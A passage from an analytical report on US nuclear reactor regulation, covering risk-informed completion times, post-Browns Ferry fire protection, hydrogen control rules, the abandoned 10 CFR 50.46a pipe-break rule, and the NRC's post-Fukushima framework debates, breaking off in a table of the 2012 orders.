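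The completion time cannot exceed 30 days, whatever the calculation allows. If an outage raised the CDF by only 2 in 100,000 per year, the budget would last half a year, but the operator would still have to finish the repair within 30 days. The limit takes effect whenever the added CDF is below about 1.2 in 10,000 per year. It keeps an operator from running a plant for months without equipment that the plant's licensing basis requires, which would in effect change the plant's design without a review.

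The 30-day limit also protects against errors in the PRA. If the true increase in CDF were ten times the calculated 2 in 100,000, a half-year outage would add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of core damage, while a 30-day outage would add about 1.6 in 100,000. The limit does not help with the 18-day repair, where the same error would mean that the operator had used ten times the risk budget.

Each repair has its own risk budget, so the risk can accumulate over repeated repairs. An operator that used a full budget once a year would add 1 in 100,000 per year to the plant's CDF, the largest increase that Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally allows. Longer repairs also leave backup equipment available less often. A diesel generator that is out of service for 18 days in a year is unavailable about 5 percent of the time. If maintenance counts toward a reliability target of 0.95, those 18 days use up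 the allowance for all causes. NRC reviewers had already found that maintenance kept many plants from meeting their targets under the blackout rule.

The NRC reported that by the end of September 2025, operators had applied to use these completion times at 71 reactors and it had approved their use at 65.

### Fire protection after Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged power, control and instrument cables. It impaired the reactor's cooling systems and prevented the operators from monitoring the reactor normally. Redundant equipment helps little in such a fire if its cables run through the same space.

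The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the rules that followed. According to GAO's *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012), the NRC issued prescriptive requirements in 1980, known as Appendix R, for plants operating before 1979 and put similar conditions in newer plants' licenses. At least one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown must survive a fire. If two redundant sets are in the same area, the operator has three main options:

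- separate them by more than 20 feet with nothing combustible between them, and install fire detectors and automatic suppression
- put a barrier between them that withstands fire for three hours
- enclose one of them in a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, and install detectors and automatic suppression.

If a plant cannot meet these requirements, it needs a separate means of shutting the reactor down.

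These rules were hard to apply to plants that had already been built. The country's 104 reactors had 80 different designs, and by April 2012 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions and deviations, almost nine per reactor. The rules also did not ensure that operators considered every important effect of a fire. Operators typically assumed that damaged cables would make only one piece of equipment at a time start, stop or move when it should not, but industry tests in 2001 showed that several such malfunctions could happen together or in quick succession.

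In 2004 the NRC allowed operators to adopt NFPA 805, a standard written by the National Fire Protection Association, instead of following the prescriptive fire protection rules. Under NFPA 805, the operator works toward performance goals and may use a fire PRA and models of how fires spread. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection* explains that where a plant does not comply with the old rules, the operator must either modify it or show that the risk is acceptably low. Both approaches have the same goals of preventing fires, putting them out quickly and protecting the equipment needed for shutdown. According to the NRC, once it has approved the transition, the operator can make some changes without further approval, including those that clearly lower the risk.

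The transition involved physical changes to plants as well as new analyses. GAO visited the two pilot plants, whose transitions the NRC approved in 2010. Operators at one were building a control facility in a separate building, from which they could shut down the reactors if a fire damaged the main shutdown circuits. They expected the changes and the PRA to end their long-term use of fire watches, in which employees look for fires because a required protection is missing or faulty. The other plant had a large amount of degraded fire wrap, the material that protects cables. Its operators added detectors that sense particles from overheating cables before there is smoke or flame, and they concluded from their analysis that the wrap was sufficient with these upgrades. Because the second plant made a physical improvement but also received relief from a fixed requirement, whether it became safer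 overall depends partly on whether the analysis was right.

As of 2012, operators of 47 reactors at 29 plants had made the transition or planned to. The NRC expected to decide on all their requests by 2016. GAO also consulted operators of six plants that were keeping the old rules, and all of them cited the cost of switching. Some operators and experts also said that a shortage of fire data made the NRC's guidance on fire PRAs too pessimistic, so operators might spend money on the wrong protections. The NRC and others disagreed.

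The Union of Concerned Scientists, by contrast, objected that the improvements came too slowly. Its *Fire When NOT Ready* complained that the Diablo Canyon plant in California was still waiting for approval nearly eight and a half years after its owner had announced the transition. The group argued that if the changes bring large safety gains, the public bears an undue risk until they are complete. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Alternate Fire Protection Rule* says that NFPA 805 can improve "an already safe operating environment".

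Both claims can be true, since a plant may meet the legal standard and still carry a risk worth reducing. But the NRC also relaxed enforcement during the transition, so related inspection findings did not automatically lead to violations or penalties. This gave operators a reason to keep to their schedules, but it made delay more serious, because known shortcomings could remain until the transition was complete.

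The NRC considered making the risk-informed approach mandatory but decided against it, partly because it was unsure it could show enough improvement to justify a new requirement. It also regarded plants that met the old rules, including those with approved exemptions, as safe. A plant whose fire risk was high but unmeasured could therefore keep following the old rules. Operators reported 152 fires between 1995 and November 2011, but NRC officials and industry representatives told GAO that no fire since 1975 had threatened an American reactor's ability to shut down safely.

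### Hydrogen control

The hydrogen that forms when a core overheats can burn or explode in the containment. The original 1978 rule dealt with the limited amount of hydrogen that a design-basis pipe break would release. According to the NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), designers assumed that up to 5 percent of the metal in the fuel tubes would react with steam, a figure that already included a fivefold allowance for uncertainty. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about 45 percent reacted.

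The NRC then added requirements for more severe accidents, and also required many plants to have recombiners, devices that turn hydrogen and oxygen back into water. Research in the 1980s and 1990s showed that the design-basis accident would release too little hydrogen to break the containment early. The danger came from severe accidents, in which recombiners designed for the smaller release would help little. The 2003 revision of 10 CFR 50.44 therefore removed the requirements for recombiners and hydrogen purge systems, and kept protections that matter in a core melt.

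| Containment type | Main protection against hydrogen after 2003 |
|---|---|
| Small containments of older boiling-water reactors (Mark I and II) | The operator must keep the atmosphere low in oxygen, so that hydrogen cannot burn |
| Mark III and ice condenser containments, which are of intermediate strength or size | Igniters must burn off hydrogen before it accumulates, for a reaction of up to 75 percent of the tube metal around the fuel |
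| Large dry and sub-atmospheric containments | None specifically to remove hydrogen; the NRC relies on their volume and strength and on early ignition |

All existing plants must still keep the containment's atmosphere mixed and monitor hydrogen. Plants that rely on a low-oxygen atmosphere must also monitor oxygen. The monitors no longer have to be safety-related, but they must work in a severe accident. The rule requires new water-cooled reactors of similar design to have protection against the hydrogen that would form if all the metal tubing around the fuel reacted.

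The risk argument was strongest for the first 24 hours of an accident. For gas that accumulated later, the NRC relied on operators to vent the containment or take other measures under guidelines the industry had adopted voluntarily. In Mark I and II containments, radiation slowly splits water and releases oxygen, so recombiners could have some value after the first day. The NRC found that maintaining them cost more than this benefit was worth.

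Licensees welcomed the change, and one said it would make the monitors more reliable. A company that sold monitors objected that radiation and airborne particles could disable commercial models. The company had a financial interest, but the objection was technically reasonable. The NRC replied that operators must allow for those conditions, that some commercial monitors measure a wider range of hydrogen concentrations, and that any loss of reliability would hardly affect the risk.

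The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a citizen group, said the change served only the licensees' financial interests, an early version of the criticism that such relief is deregulation. It also argued that the NRC was relying on limited data from Three Mile Island. The NRC pointed to two decades of severe accident research, which answers the complaint about data reasonably well. But the NRC's study also suggested that some plants might need stronger hydrogen controls, because igniters need electricity and may fail in a station blackout. The agency left that question to a separate review while it removed the recombiner requirement. It required backup power for the igniters only after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

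After hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings at Fukushima, The New York Times' *U.S. Dropped Nuclear Rule Meant to Avert Hydrogen Explosions* drew attention to the 2003 change. Recombiners designed for the old 5 percent release would probably have made little difference in accidents that produced far more hydrogen. In October 2011, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the NRC for stricter controls to cover all the hydrogen a severe accident might produce.

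The NRC refused nine years later, in *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020). For the Surry plant, which has a sub-atmospheric containment, simulations of a severe blackout produced as much hydrogen as would come from reacting 35 to 83 percent of the metal in the fuel tubes. In none of them did burning hydrogen cause the containment to fail early. Ice condenser containments failed early only in simulations without working igniters.

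The rule's 75 percent figure was harder to justify for Mark III containments, where calculations gave a reaction equivalent to about 90 percent of the tube metal. The NRC kept the figure because the estimated risk was so far below the safety goals that a stricter requirement would not substantially improve safety.

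## The abandoned attempt to reduce the pipe break that plants must be designed for

In 1999 the NRC decided to use risk findings to revise the technical requirements for reactors, and the hydrogen rule of 2003 was the first result. It also reconsidered a requirement in 10 CFR 50.46 that affects far more of the plant. Under this requirement, the emergency cooling must cope with a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, an accident the agency considers very rare. The NRC spent more than a decade on an optional alternative, 10 CFR 50.46a, which would have relaxed the rules for the largest breaks, but abandoned it in 2016.

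### How the largest pipe came to set the design

In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the cooling circuit and the ordinary systems can neither stop the leak nor replace the water. Designers of the first commercial plants assumed that such an accident might melt much of the fuel, and they relied on the containment to hold the result. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), reviewers of larger reactors realized in 1966 that a containment might not survive a core meltdown. The next year, a task force concluded that these plants needed reliable, high-capacity emergency cooling. The regulator made this a requirement in General Design Criterion 35 in 1971 and added detailed limits in 10 CFR 50.46 in 1974.

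The worst break that operators must analyze is a "double-ended guillotine break", in which the largest pipe breaks completely in two and water pours out of both ends. In a pressurized-water reactor, this pipe is about 30 inches across. Criterion 35 requires the emergency cooling to handle this break even if the plant has lost either grid power or its own generators, and one other component has failed. Since 1988, operators have been allowed to replace the pessimistic 1974 calculation with a realistic one if they quantify its uncertainty, but they must still assume the same break and failures.

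Such a break would empty most of the reactor vessel in under a minute. Tanks of water under gas pressure, called accumulators, would discharge into the circuit, and electric pumps would then have to take over before the fuel became too hot. Designers must assume that grid power is lost, so the diesel generators that supply the pumps have only seconds to start. The largest break therefore influences how many accumulators a plant needs, how fast its diesels and valves must act, how its containment sprays work and how the fuel is arranged. At most plants, the temperature that the fuel tubes would reach in a loss-of-coolant accident also limits how the reactor may run.

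The diesels are the best example of a requirement that can reduce safety as well as cost the operator money. In *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.46* (2004), a letter to the NRC staff, the ACRS explained that operators have to test whether the engines can start so quickly, and that these tests wear them out. This makes the engines less reliable in more likely accidents, where a slower start would be enough.

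### From the petition to the 2005 proposal

The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC in February 2002 to let operators design for a smaller maximum break if the head of the agency's reactor office approved it. Most of the comments came from the industry and supported the petition. A few commenters worried that redesigning plants around a smaller break could weaken defense in depth and reduce safety margins.

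At first the Commission was willing to allow changes only in how plants operate. In March 2003 it told the staff to prepare a rule under which operators might, for example, connect equipment to the diesel generators in a different order, but could not remove installed safety systems. The industry wanted more. In July 2004, after the staff asked for clearer instructions, the Commission agreed to allow changes in design as well and to take the largest breaks out of the design basis. But plants still had to be able to cope with every break up to a complete break of the largest pipe, a condition that shaped the rest of the attempt.

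The industry had a long list of uses for the rule, including fewer accumulators, slower diesel starts and higher reactor power. The Nuclear Energy Institute told the NRC about six possible changes and expected that all of them would most likely improve safety. The ACRS accepted that the rule could lower risk by letting operators adapt their systems to small breaks, which are more likely than large ones, but it expected operators to raise power, which would increase risk.

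### How the NRC chose the transition break size

The November 2005 proposal divided pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Breaks up to that size would remain design-basis accidents, with all the existing assumptions, while larger breaks would become beyond-design-basis events.

The NRC started from the size of break that would occur about once in 100,000 reactor-years, or once in 1,000 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. American reactors had run for only a little over 3,000 reactor-years. The older estimates were weak because the Reactor Safety Study and NUREG-1150 had relied mainly on data from pipes outside the nuclear industry, and no earlier study had distinguished among breaks more than six inches wide.

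The agency therefore asked 12 experts to estimate how often cracking, thinning and other deterioration would cause breaks of various sizes. This method, called expert elicitation, turns specialists' judgments into probabilities when there are too few failures to calculate them from. The experts gave estimates for a typical plant over a 60-year life and stated how uncertain they were. The agency published the results in draft as NUREG-1829.

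The experts' estimates differed widely, so the answer depended on how the staff averaged them. If one expert puts the frequency of a break at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, which mostly reflects the higher estimate. The geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, is 1 in 100,000. The staff calculated both averages, which accounts for much of the spread in the diameters below.

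The staff also considered the 95th percentile of the frequency estimate, as well as the mean. A break diameter based on the 95th percentile meets the target even if the true frequency is near the top of the range that the experts considered plausible. The staff preferred this stricter criterion because expert opinion deserves less weight than data on actual failures.

| Basis for the diameter | Pressurized-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
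|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 | 4 to 7 inches | 6 to 14 inches |
| 95th percentile of 1 in 100,000 | 6 to 10 inches | 13 to 20 inches |
| Proposed transition break size | Largest pipe attached to the main loop, typically 10.1 to 11.2 inches inside | Larger of the feedwater and residual heat removal pipes, about 20 inches |

The last row includes an upward adjustment because the experts had considered only deterioration in normal operation. The staff checked other causes separately. Stuck valves and blown seals would make smaller openings than the proposed size. Heavy loads that might fall on a pipe are seldom lifted while the reactor is running. Earthquakes were harder to judge, and the staff were still studying them when the proposal came out.

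The staff then raised the limit to match the sizes of actual pipes. In a pressurized-water reactor, the main loop's pipes are far wider than the pipes attached to them, have thicker walls and, in the experts' view, are much less likely to break. For boiling-water reactors, the estimated frequency of breaks dropped markedly beyond 18 to 20 inches. The NRC also hoped that a higher limit would spare operators from undoing modifications if estimates of break frequency later rose.

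An earlier draft doubled the area of the opening, as if water escaped from both ends of the attached pipe. The ACRS called this overly conservative in 2004, and the NRC dropped it. Without the doubling, the opening in a pressurized-water reactor is about 0.7 square feet. A complete break of the main pipe creates an opening of 8 or 9 square feet, roughly twelve times as large.

The experts based their estimates on plants running much as before, but many operators wanted the rule so that they could raise power. Raising power can speed up flow, which can wear pipes and make them vibrate. The NRC intended to ask these operators to explain why their pipes would not break more often.

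### Looser rules for the larger breaks

Operators would still have had to show by calculation that the core survives the largest break, but they could have made more favorable assumptions.

| | Up to the transition break size | Above it (2005 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | Assumed lost | May be assumed available |
| Additional failure | Worst single failure | None |
| Equipment counted | Safety systems only | Any equipment with data to support its availability |
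| Plant conditions | The least favorable allowed | Normal |
| Result required | Fuel tubes below 2,200 °F, limits on oxidation and hydrogen, core stays coolable | Core stays coolable |
| NRC approval of the calculation method | Required | Not required |

The ACRS supported this arrangement in 2004. It wanted "reasonable assurance" that the core would remain coolable after the largest break, but saw no need to assume that such a rare event would coincide with both a loss of grid power and a failed component. The staff answered in the NRC's *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.46* (2005) that the rule would still require plants to be able to cope with the largest break. They also asked the industry to quantify the safety benefits of a smaller transition break size and promised to consider them.

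This is the same argument that structuralists make for a containment, but applied to pumps. The looser assumptions weaken the protection against errors in the experts' estimates but don't remove it.

The condition also limited what an operator could gain. Most emergency cooling systems have at least two sets of pumps, called trains, either of which can handle the accident. Without the single-failure assumption, an operator could raise the reactor's power until the largest break required both. The plant then could not handle that break whenever one train was out of service for maintenance. The 2005 proposal prohibited running the reactor in that state for any length of time, so the operator would have had to reduce power or shut down each time a train needed maintenance.

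Under a second set of conditions, an operator that adopted the rule would have had to assess the risk of every later change to the plant, even those unrelated to pipe breaks. The total increase in core damage frequency from these changes would have had to stay "small", generally below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally applies that figure to a single request, so the proposal would have added a limit on cumulative risk, which the guide lacks. In a 2005 letter, the ACRS asked why the rule had to specify a process that was already in the guide.

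### Objections from the industry and the ACRS

The industry supported the proposal's aim but opposed the rule as drafted. In *Comments on Proposed Rule 10 CFR Part 50, RIN 3150-AH29*, Pietrangelo (2006) wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute that large steel pipes are much less likely to break than small ones, and that the existing rule wastes attention on the wrong accident. He agreed that plants should remain able to cope with a large break. But he argued that the proposed operating restrictions "would remove any potential benefit", and called the draft rule "not a viable option for licensees". In his view, the existing maintenance rule and technical specifications already controlled which equipment could be out of service.

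Five plant operators told the NRC that they would not use the rule because assessing every change was too burdensome. Operators of boiling-water reactors also thought the transition break size proposed for their plants was too large. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested a 16-inch pipe instead, saying the proposed size might give those plants little or no benefit.

The staff responded with the NRC's *Draft Final Rule Language* (2006), which substantially changed the requirements for assessing risk and extended the rule to new reactors similar to existing ones. In November 2006 the ACRS advised against issuing the rule in that form. Its letter appears in the NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2007).

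The ACRS objected mainly that the rule gave too little assurance that plants would survive a break above the transition size. Equipment needed only for such breaks might lose its safety-related status, receive less maintenance and disappear from the technical specifications. The ACRS accepted that the rarity of these breaks justified some relief, but it wanted the relief to come from dropping the assumptions that offsite power is lost and that a single failure occurs, while keeping the equipment itself under special control. It also wanted the NRC to approve the computer codes that operators used to analyze the largest breaks.

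Earthquakes were a problem for the looser assumptions. A pipe break and the loss of the grid are normally independent, so they are very unlikely to happen together, but an earthquake strong enough to break reactor piping would very likely bring down the grid too. The staff found that, at the plants they studied, even strong earthquakes would probably break only pipes already cracked at least 30 to 40 percent of the way through the wall. The committee thought such cracks very unlikely, but because earthquake hazards vary from site to site, it wanted each operator to show that the results applied to its own plant.

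The ACRS also suggested that the smaller break size the boiling-water reactor owners wanted could be acceptable if the NRC strengthened the protection against the largest breaks, because the accuracy of the experts' frequency estimates would then matter less. Among other things, a smaller size would allow the slower diesel starts that almost everyone favored.

Two members went further in separate comments. Sanjoy Banerjee wanted outside experts to review NUREG-1829 because the initial estimates had diverged widely and he doubted the methods used to narrow them. Graham Wallis, the committee's chairman, was not persuaded that the rule was needed. He thought operators and the staff could take account of break probabilities under the realistic option that had existed since 1988.

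### The revised proposal of 2009

In August 2009 the NRC published a second version for comment, also called *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009). It met several of the ACRS's demands. The NRC would have to approve the calculation methods for the largest breaks, and the plant's own generators would have to be able to power all the equipment needed to cope with them, even if staff had to connect it by hand. Each operator would also have to show that its earthquake risk was low enough. The industry had objected to this last requirement, citing a study of three plants in which the highest estimate for pipe breaks caused by failing supports was 6 in a million per year. That is not far below the target of 1 in 100,000, and three plants cannot represent the whole fleet.

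The NRC also made concessions to operators. They would have to assess only the changes that the new rule made possible, and they could run a reactor for up to 14 days in any 12 months without having shown that it could survive the largest break.

The 14 days were a compromise between two calculations. Under one NRC guideline, designers may neglect events rarer than 1 in 10 million per year. If large breaks happen once in 100,000 years, a plant can be unprotected for one hundredth of the year, or about four days, before the combined probability reaches that level. A guideline for taking safety equipment out of service gave about 18 days. The NRC admitted that neither guideline fitted the case exactly, and chose 14 days to leave time for useful maintenance. It considered the restriction "necessary and prudent", though it conceded that it could reduce the rule's benefits.

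The NRC had strengthened the protection against large breaks, as the ACRS wanted, but it still did not give boiling-water reactor owners the smaller break size that was the other half of the trade. It also kept the right to increase the transition break size later without satisfying the backfit rule. Operators might then have had to alter their plants again, and the NRC had tried and failed to write clear criteria for when this would happen.

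### Why the rule failed

The staff sent a final rule to the Commission in December 2010. The Commission suspended its review three months later, when the Fukushima accident took priority. In April 2012 the staff withdrew the rule to check whether it was compatible with the broader changes then under discussion. In January 2016 they put it on a list of work to drop, and the Commission agreed that April.

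The NRC explained in an October 2016 notice why it was dropping the rule. Industry representatives had said at a public meeting that companies would not be interested in using it, and the staff understood that their concern was the burden. The boiling-water reactor owners had found it extremely difficult to compare the rule's costs and benefits because nobody knew what adopting it would cost. Since the rule was voluntary, the NRC thought dropping it would do little harm to the agency's mission.

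The NRC's change in priorities after Fukushima explains when work on the rule stopped better than it explains why the attempt failed. Without the accident, the Commission might well have issued the rule in 2011. But five operators had rejected the first version five years before the accident, and a rule that few operators used would have changed little. If the industry had strongly wanted the rule, the NRC would also have had a reason to resume work on it after 2012.

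Uncertainty about the frequencies contributed only indirectly to the rule's abandonment. The staff had allowed for it by choosing a generous break size, and the 2016 notice does not give it as a reason for stopping. But because the figures rested on the judgment of 12 people and left out the effects of higher power, the NRC and the ACRS would not rely on them alone. They insisted that plants remain able to survive the largest break and added conditions to ensure this.

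Those conditions are the best explanation for the lack of interest, but defense in depth did not remove all of the benefit. The Westinghouse Owners Group, which represented operators of pressurized-water reactors, found substantial potential benefits even with the larger transition break size. The industry accepted that plants should be able to cope with the largest break. It objected to what the NRC required as proof, such as the limits on maintenance and the assessment of every change. The assessment requirement came from the risk-informed side of the rule. An operator would have needed a broad PRA, regular updates and a running account of added risk, in addition to an analysis of the largest break. The 2009 version reduced this work, but apparently not enough to persuade operators.

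The NRC could have made the rule more attractive by asking for less proof, but some of that proof was needed. Pietrangelo maintained that the rule could only improve the focus on important accidents. The ACRS expected that operators of pressurized-water reactors would use it to raise power, which would "clearly decrease safety margins", even for the smaller and more likely breaks. Slower diesel starts would have improved safety under almost any assumption about pipe breaks, whereas higher power was safe only if the estimates were roughly right or the plant could still cope with a large break. A narrower rule that allowed only changes like slower diesel starts would have been easier to justify but worth less to operators.

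### What became of the idea

Emergency cooling still had to be designed for the double-ended break, and operators could still use the realistic calculation that Wallis preferred. The NRC left the 2002 petition to be decided separately and said it would announce any similar rulemaking as a new project.

The largest break has since become important for another reason. Utilities want fuel that contains more uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, and can stay in the reactor longer. Pellets used for a long time can crumble when they heat up quickly. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the fragments may slide down inside a swollen fuel tube and escape into the cooling water if the tube bursts. Engineers call this fuel fragmentation, relocation and dispersal. The 1974 limits on tube temperature and oxidation do not directly address it.

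In July 2026 the NRC included its rulemaking on fuel enriched above 5 percent uranium-235 in a larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal is meant to make such fuel easier to license, and the NRC says the new requirements would also address fuel fragmentation, relocation and dispersal.

A larger break generally heats more tubes to the point of bursting, so looser assumptions for the largest breaks, like those in 50.46a, would make the new fuel easier to justify. But under 50.46a an operator would still have had to show that the core stays coolable, and fuel scattered through the cooling circuit could make that harder.

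## After Fukushima: new fixed requirements and a rejected general framework

The Fukushima accident interrupted work on the pipe-break rule and led the NRC to reconsider how it treated accidents outside the design basis. The agency soon ordered new safety equipment, in most cases without a cost-benefit test. But it declined to adopt a general method for deciding when to impose new requirements for such accidents.

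### How one flood defeated several layers

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. Three of the six boiling-water reactors at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant were running, and they shut down automatically. The plant lost grid power, and its emergency diesels started as intended. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 meters high reached the site. The tsunami exceeded the plant's flood protection by about 8 meters, according to *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011).

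The flood cut off all alternating-current (AC) power at Units 1 to 5. The operators kept some cooling going with batteries and pumps that did not need AC power. Cooling failed after several hours at Unit 1, about 36 hours at Unit 3 and about 71 hours at Unit 2, and the fuel overheated soon afterward. Hydrogen escaped into the reactor buildings and exploded. The crews worked in near darkness with few instruments, could not monitor the used-fuel pools, and got little outside help because the tsunami had devastated the surrounding area.

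The plant had spare equipment and several barriers, but one flood disabled much of the equipment at once. Another diesel generator of the same type in the same place would have added little protection. One air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6, which stood farther north on somewhat higher ground, kept running. The operators connected it to Unit 5 as well and brought both reactors to a safe shutdown.

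### The patchwork

The NRC gave a task force of senior officials, led by Charles Miller, 90 days to review its rules. The task force found no imminent risk at American plants and thought a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely there. But it called the requirements for accidents beyond the design basis a "patchwork", because the agency had added them one at a time and to different standards.

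| Type of safeguard | Examples | How the NRC controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis requirements | Emergency cooling; protection against the flood and earthquake assumed for the site | Full quality assurance and regular inspection |
| Rules for particular beyond-design-basis events | Failure to shut down, station blackout, loss of large areas to fire or explosion | Quality standards that varied from rule to rule; less attention from inspectors |
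| Voluntary industry programs | Guidelines for managing a core melt; containment vents at many boiling-water reactors | Little inspection, because there was no requirement to enforce |

Miller and colleagues traced this partly to a habit of equating the design basis with adequate protection. The NRC then treated anything further as an improvement that had to justify its cost. The agency's guidelines for judging such improvements mentioned defense in depth only twice in 46 pages.

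The task force wanted the NRC to revise its view of what adequate protection requires. The NRC had done so after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions although it had found no immediate threat to them. The task force reasoned that protection is adequate only if each layer of defense (protection against natural hazards, mitigation of accidents, and emergency planning) is complete and effective. This is close to the structuralist view, although the task force also wanted PRA to support and modify the layers.

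Its Recommendation 1 was for a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" that balances defense in depth with risk. A separate part of the regulations would hold "extended design-basis" requirements. PRA would help sort events by frequency. More frequent events would stay in the design basis under strict quality standards, while rarer but important ones would go into the new category under standards suited to them.

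The framework would not itself have added or removed any requirement, but it could later have led to both. The NRC might have made some voluntary measures compulsory and moved some design-basis requirements into the new category. The task force suggested that pipe breaks above the transition size would fit naturally there. It did not make the hardest decision, which was the frequency at which an event would move from one category to the other.

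### The Apostolakis report and the staff's three proposals

When the accident happened, a second group, led by Commissioner Apostolakis, was already studying how the NRC should regulate reactors and other uses of nuclear material 10 to 15 years later. Its report, *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues, 2012, also called NUREG-2150), found that defense in depth had served the agency well, but that the NRC applied it inconsistently and had no guidance on how much was enough.

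The group proposed making risk management the agency's stated objective. Engineers would provide barriers, controls and trained staff, and use both risk assessment and traditional analysis to check that the risk from the failure of these protections stayed acceptably low. Acceptable risk would not always have to be expressed as a number. The Commission would first issue a policy statement covering all the agency's programs. The group acknowledged that the approach might need new numerical guidelines, new standards for risk assessment and a long-term commitment from the agency's leaders.

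The staff had to take both reports into account, but proposed something much smaller. Satorius (2013), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, also known as SECY-13-0132, asked the Commission to approve three activities:

1. Create a "design-basis extension" category, with guidance on how to write future requirements for events in it.
2. Write a policy statement that defines defense in depth, with criteria for deciding whether a plant has enough.
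3. Clarify when the NRC may rely on voluntary industry programs, and check that operators maintain the most important ones.

The staff would create the new category through internal guidance, without changing the regulations. It would affect only future requirements. The NRC would apply it to all plants or to groups of similar plants, without searching for weaknesses at individual sites. Operators of existing reactors would still not have to maintain a PRA. The first two activities would each take three to four years.

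Satorius said that the task force's full framework would not substantively improve safety and could draw resources away from more useful work, especially since plants were already getting new equipment. The NRC staff conceded that their own proposals were not needed to maintain safety. When the Nuclear Energy Institute commented that the changes offered little safety benefit, the staff agreed that safety was not the main focus. They expected the changes mainly to improve clarity and efficiency, with only modest gains in safety.

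The proposed policy on defense in depth addressed a problem that the staff had documented in detail. An NRC survey of more than 50 years of documents found broad agreement on why plants need defense in depth, but less on how to tell whether a plant has enough. One criterion limited how often the containment may fail, while another required only that the plant's backup systems and barriers be enough to meet the risk guidelines.

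### Why the Commission said no

In May 2014 the Commission rejected most of the package. The NRC voting record shows that the five commissioners had very different reasons.

| Commissioner | New category of events | Policy on defense in depth | Voluntary programs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison Macfarlane (chairman) | Move to the work on Apostolakis's framework | Move to the same work | Approve | A category for future rules only would leave existing gaps open |
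| Kristine Svinicki | Reject | Reject | Reject | The existing system worked, and the staff had underestimated the cost |
| George Apostolakis | Reject as proposed | Wait for a decision on his framework | Approve | The proposals were too limited and made too little use of PRA |
| William Magwood | Reject | Wait for the same decision | Review the most important ones only | The benefit did not justify the effort |
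| William Ostendorff | Approve | Approve | Approve | Modest guidance would make future rules more consistent |

Svinicki and Apostolakis both opposed the new category, but for nearly opposite reasons. Svinicki argued that the agency's response to Fukushima had shown that the existing process worked. She doubted that the changes would be cheap, because earlier NRC cost estimates had been too low "by orders of magnitude". She also objected that the staff would create the category outside the public rulemaking process and so encroach on the Commission's authority to decide what adequate protection requires. She read the staff's history of defense in depth as evidence of a coherent approach that benefited from its flexibility.

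Apostolakis said the proposals did "not come close" to what the task force had envisioned. The staff had described how to write requirements for events in the new category, but not how to decide which events belonged in it. He pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency tells designers to select comparable events using engineering judgment together with deterministic and probabilistic assessments. He also wanted risk assessments of individual sites. The staff doubted that these would justify their cost. He replied that the staff had not analyzed the question rigorously and had apparently counted the cost of PRAs that operators were already preparing for other reasons.

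Magwood thought a middle category would be "pointless, extraneous, and confusing". The new order on portable equipment was meant to help crews respond to a wide range of disasters, so he saw no reason to decide which events belonged in the category. He and Ostendorff rejected the idea that adding rules in response to experience was a defect. But Ostendorff gave a practical example of the problem the task force had described. The staff had struggled to decide what quality standards should apply to the new fuel-pool instruments and portable equipment, and he thought the proposed guidance would have made those decisions clearer.

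Svinicki had a good case against spending years on proposals that the staff considered unnecessary for safety. Her argument from the response to Fukushima is weaker. That response showed that the NRC could act quickly after a disaster, but the task force also wanted to know whether the agency would find the next serious gap before an accident exposed it. As Apostolakis noted, the proposed category would not have helped much with that either, because it included no systematic search.

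Action on the voluntary programs had more support. After the accident, inspectors had found that operators inconsistently applied the guidelines for managing a core melt. Every commissioner except Svinicki therefore wanted the staff at least to review the most important programs.

The NRC (2014) told Congress that the Commission had "largely disapproved" the recommendations and wanted the staff to re-examine their aims as part of the work on Apostolakis's framework. That work needed good risk information, but in August 2014 the Commission rejected Magwood's proposal to require operators of existing reactors to submit PRA information and keep their PRAs up to date (Vietti-Cook, 2014, *Improving Safety and Regulatory Effectiveness by Enhancing the NRC's Framework*). All operators already had PRAs, but the task force had observed that these varied in scope and generally did not have to meet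 NRC-endorsed standards.

The NRC staff later brought the re-examined proposals back to the Commission and asked it to decide on the wider framework. In March 2016 the Commission closed the matter and kept the existing system. It did not adopt an agency-wide policy on risk management, add a new category of events, or define defense in depth for all reactor decisions. It asked only for clearer guidance on defense in depth in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

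### The orders of 2012

While the framework was under discussion, the NRC moved much faster on equipment. The staff sorted the task force's recommendations into three tiers by urgency and readiness, so the most urgent measures did not have to wait for the outcome of Recommendation 1. The third tier included recommendations that needed further study and, according to the NRC, any that depended on that outcome.

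On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, the Commission issued three orders.

| Order | What operators had to provide | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| EA-12-049 | Means of cooling the core and the used fuel and protecting the containment after a disaster that cuts off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water | Adequate protection |
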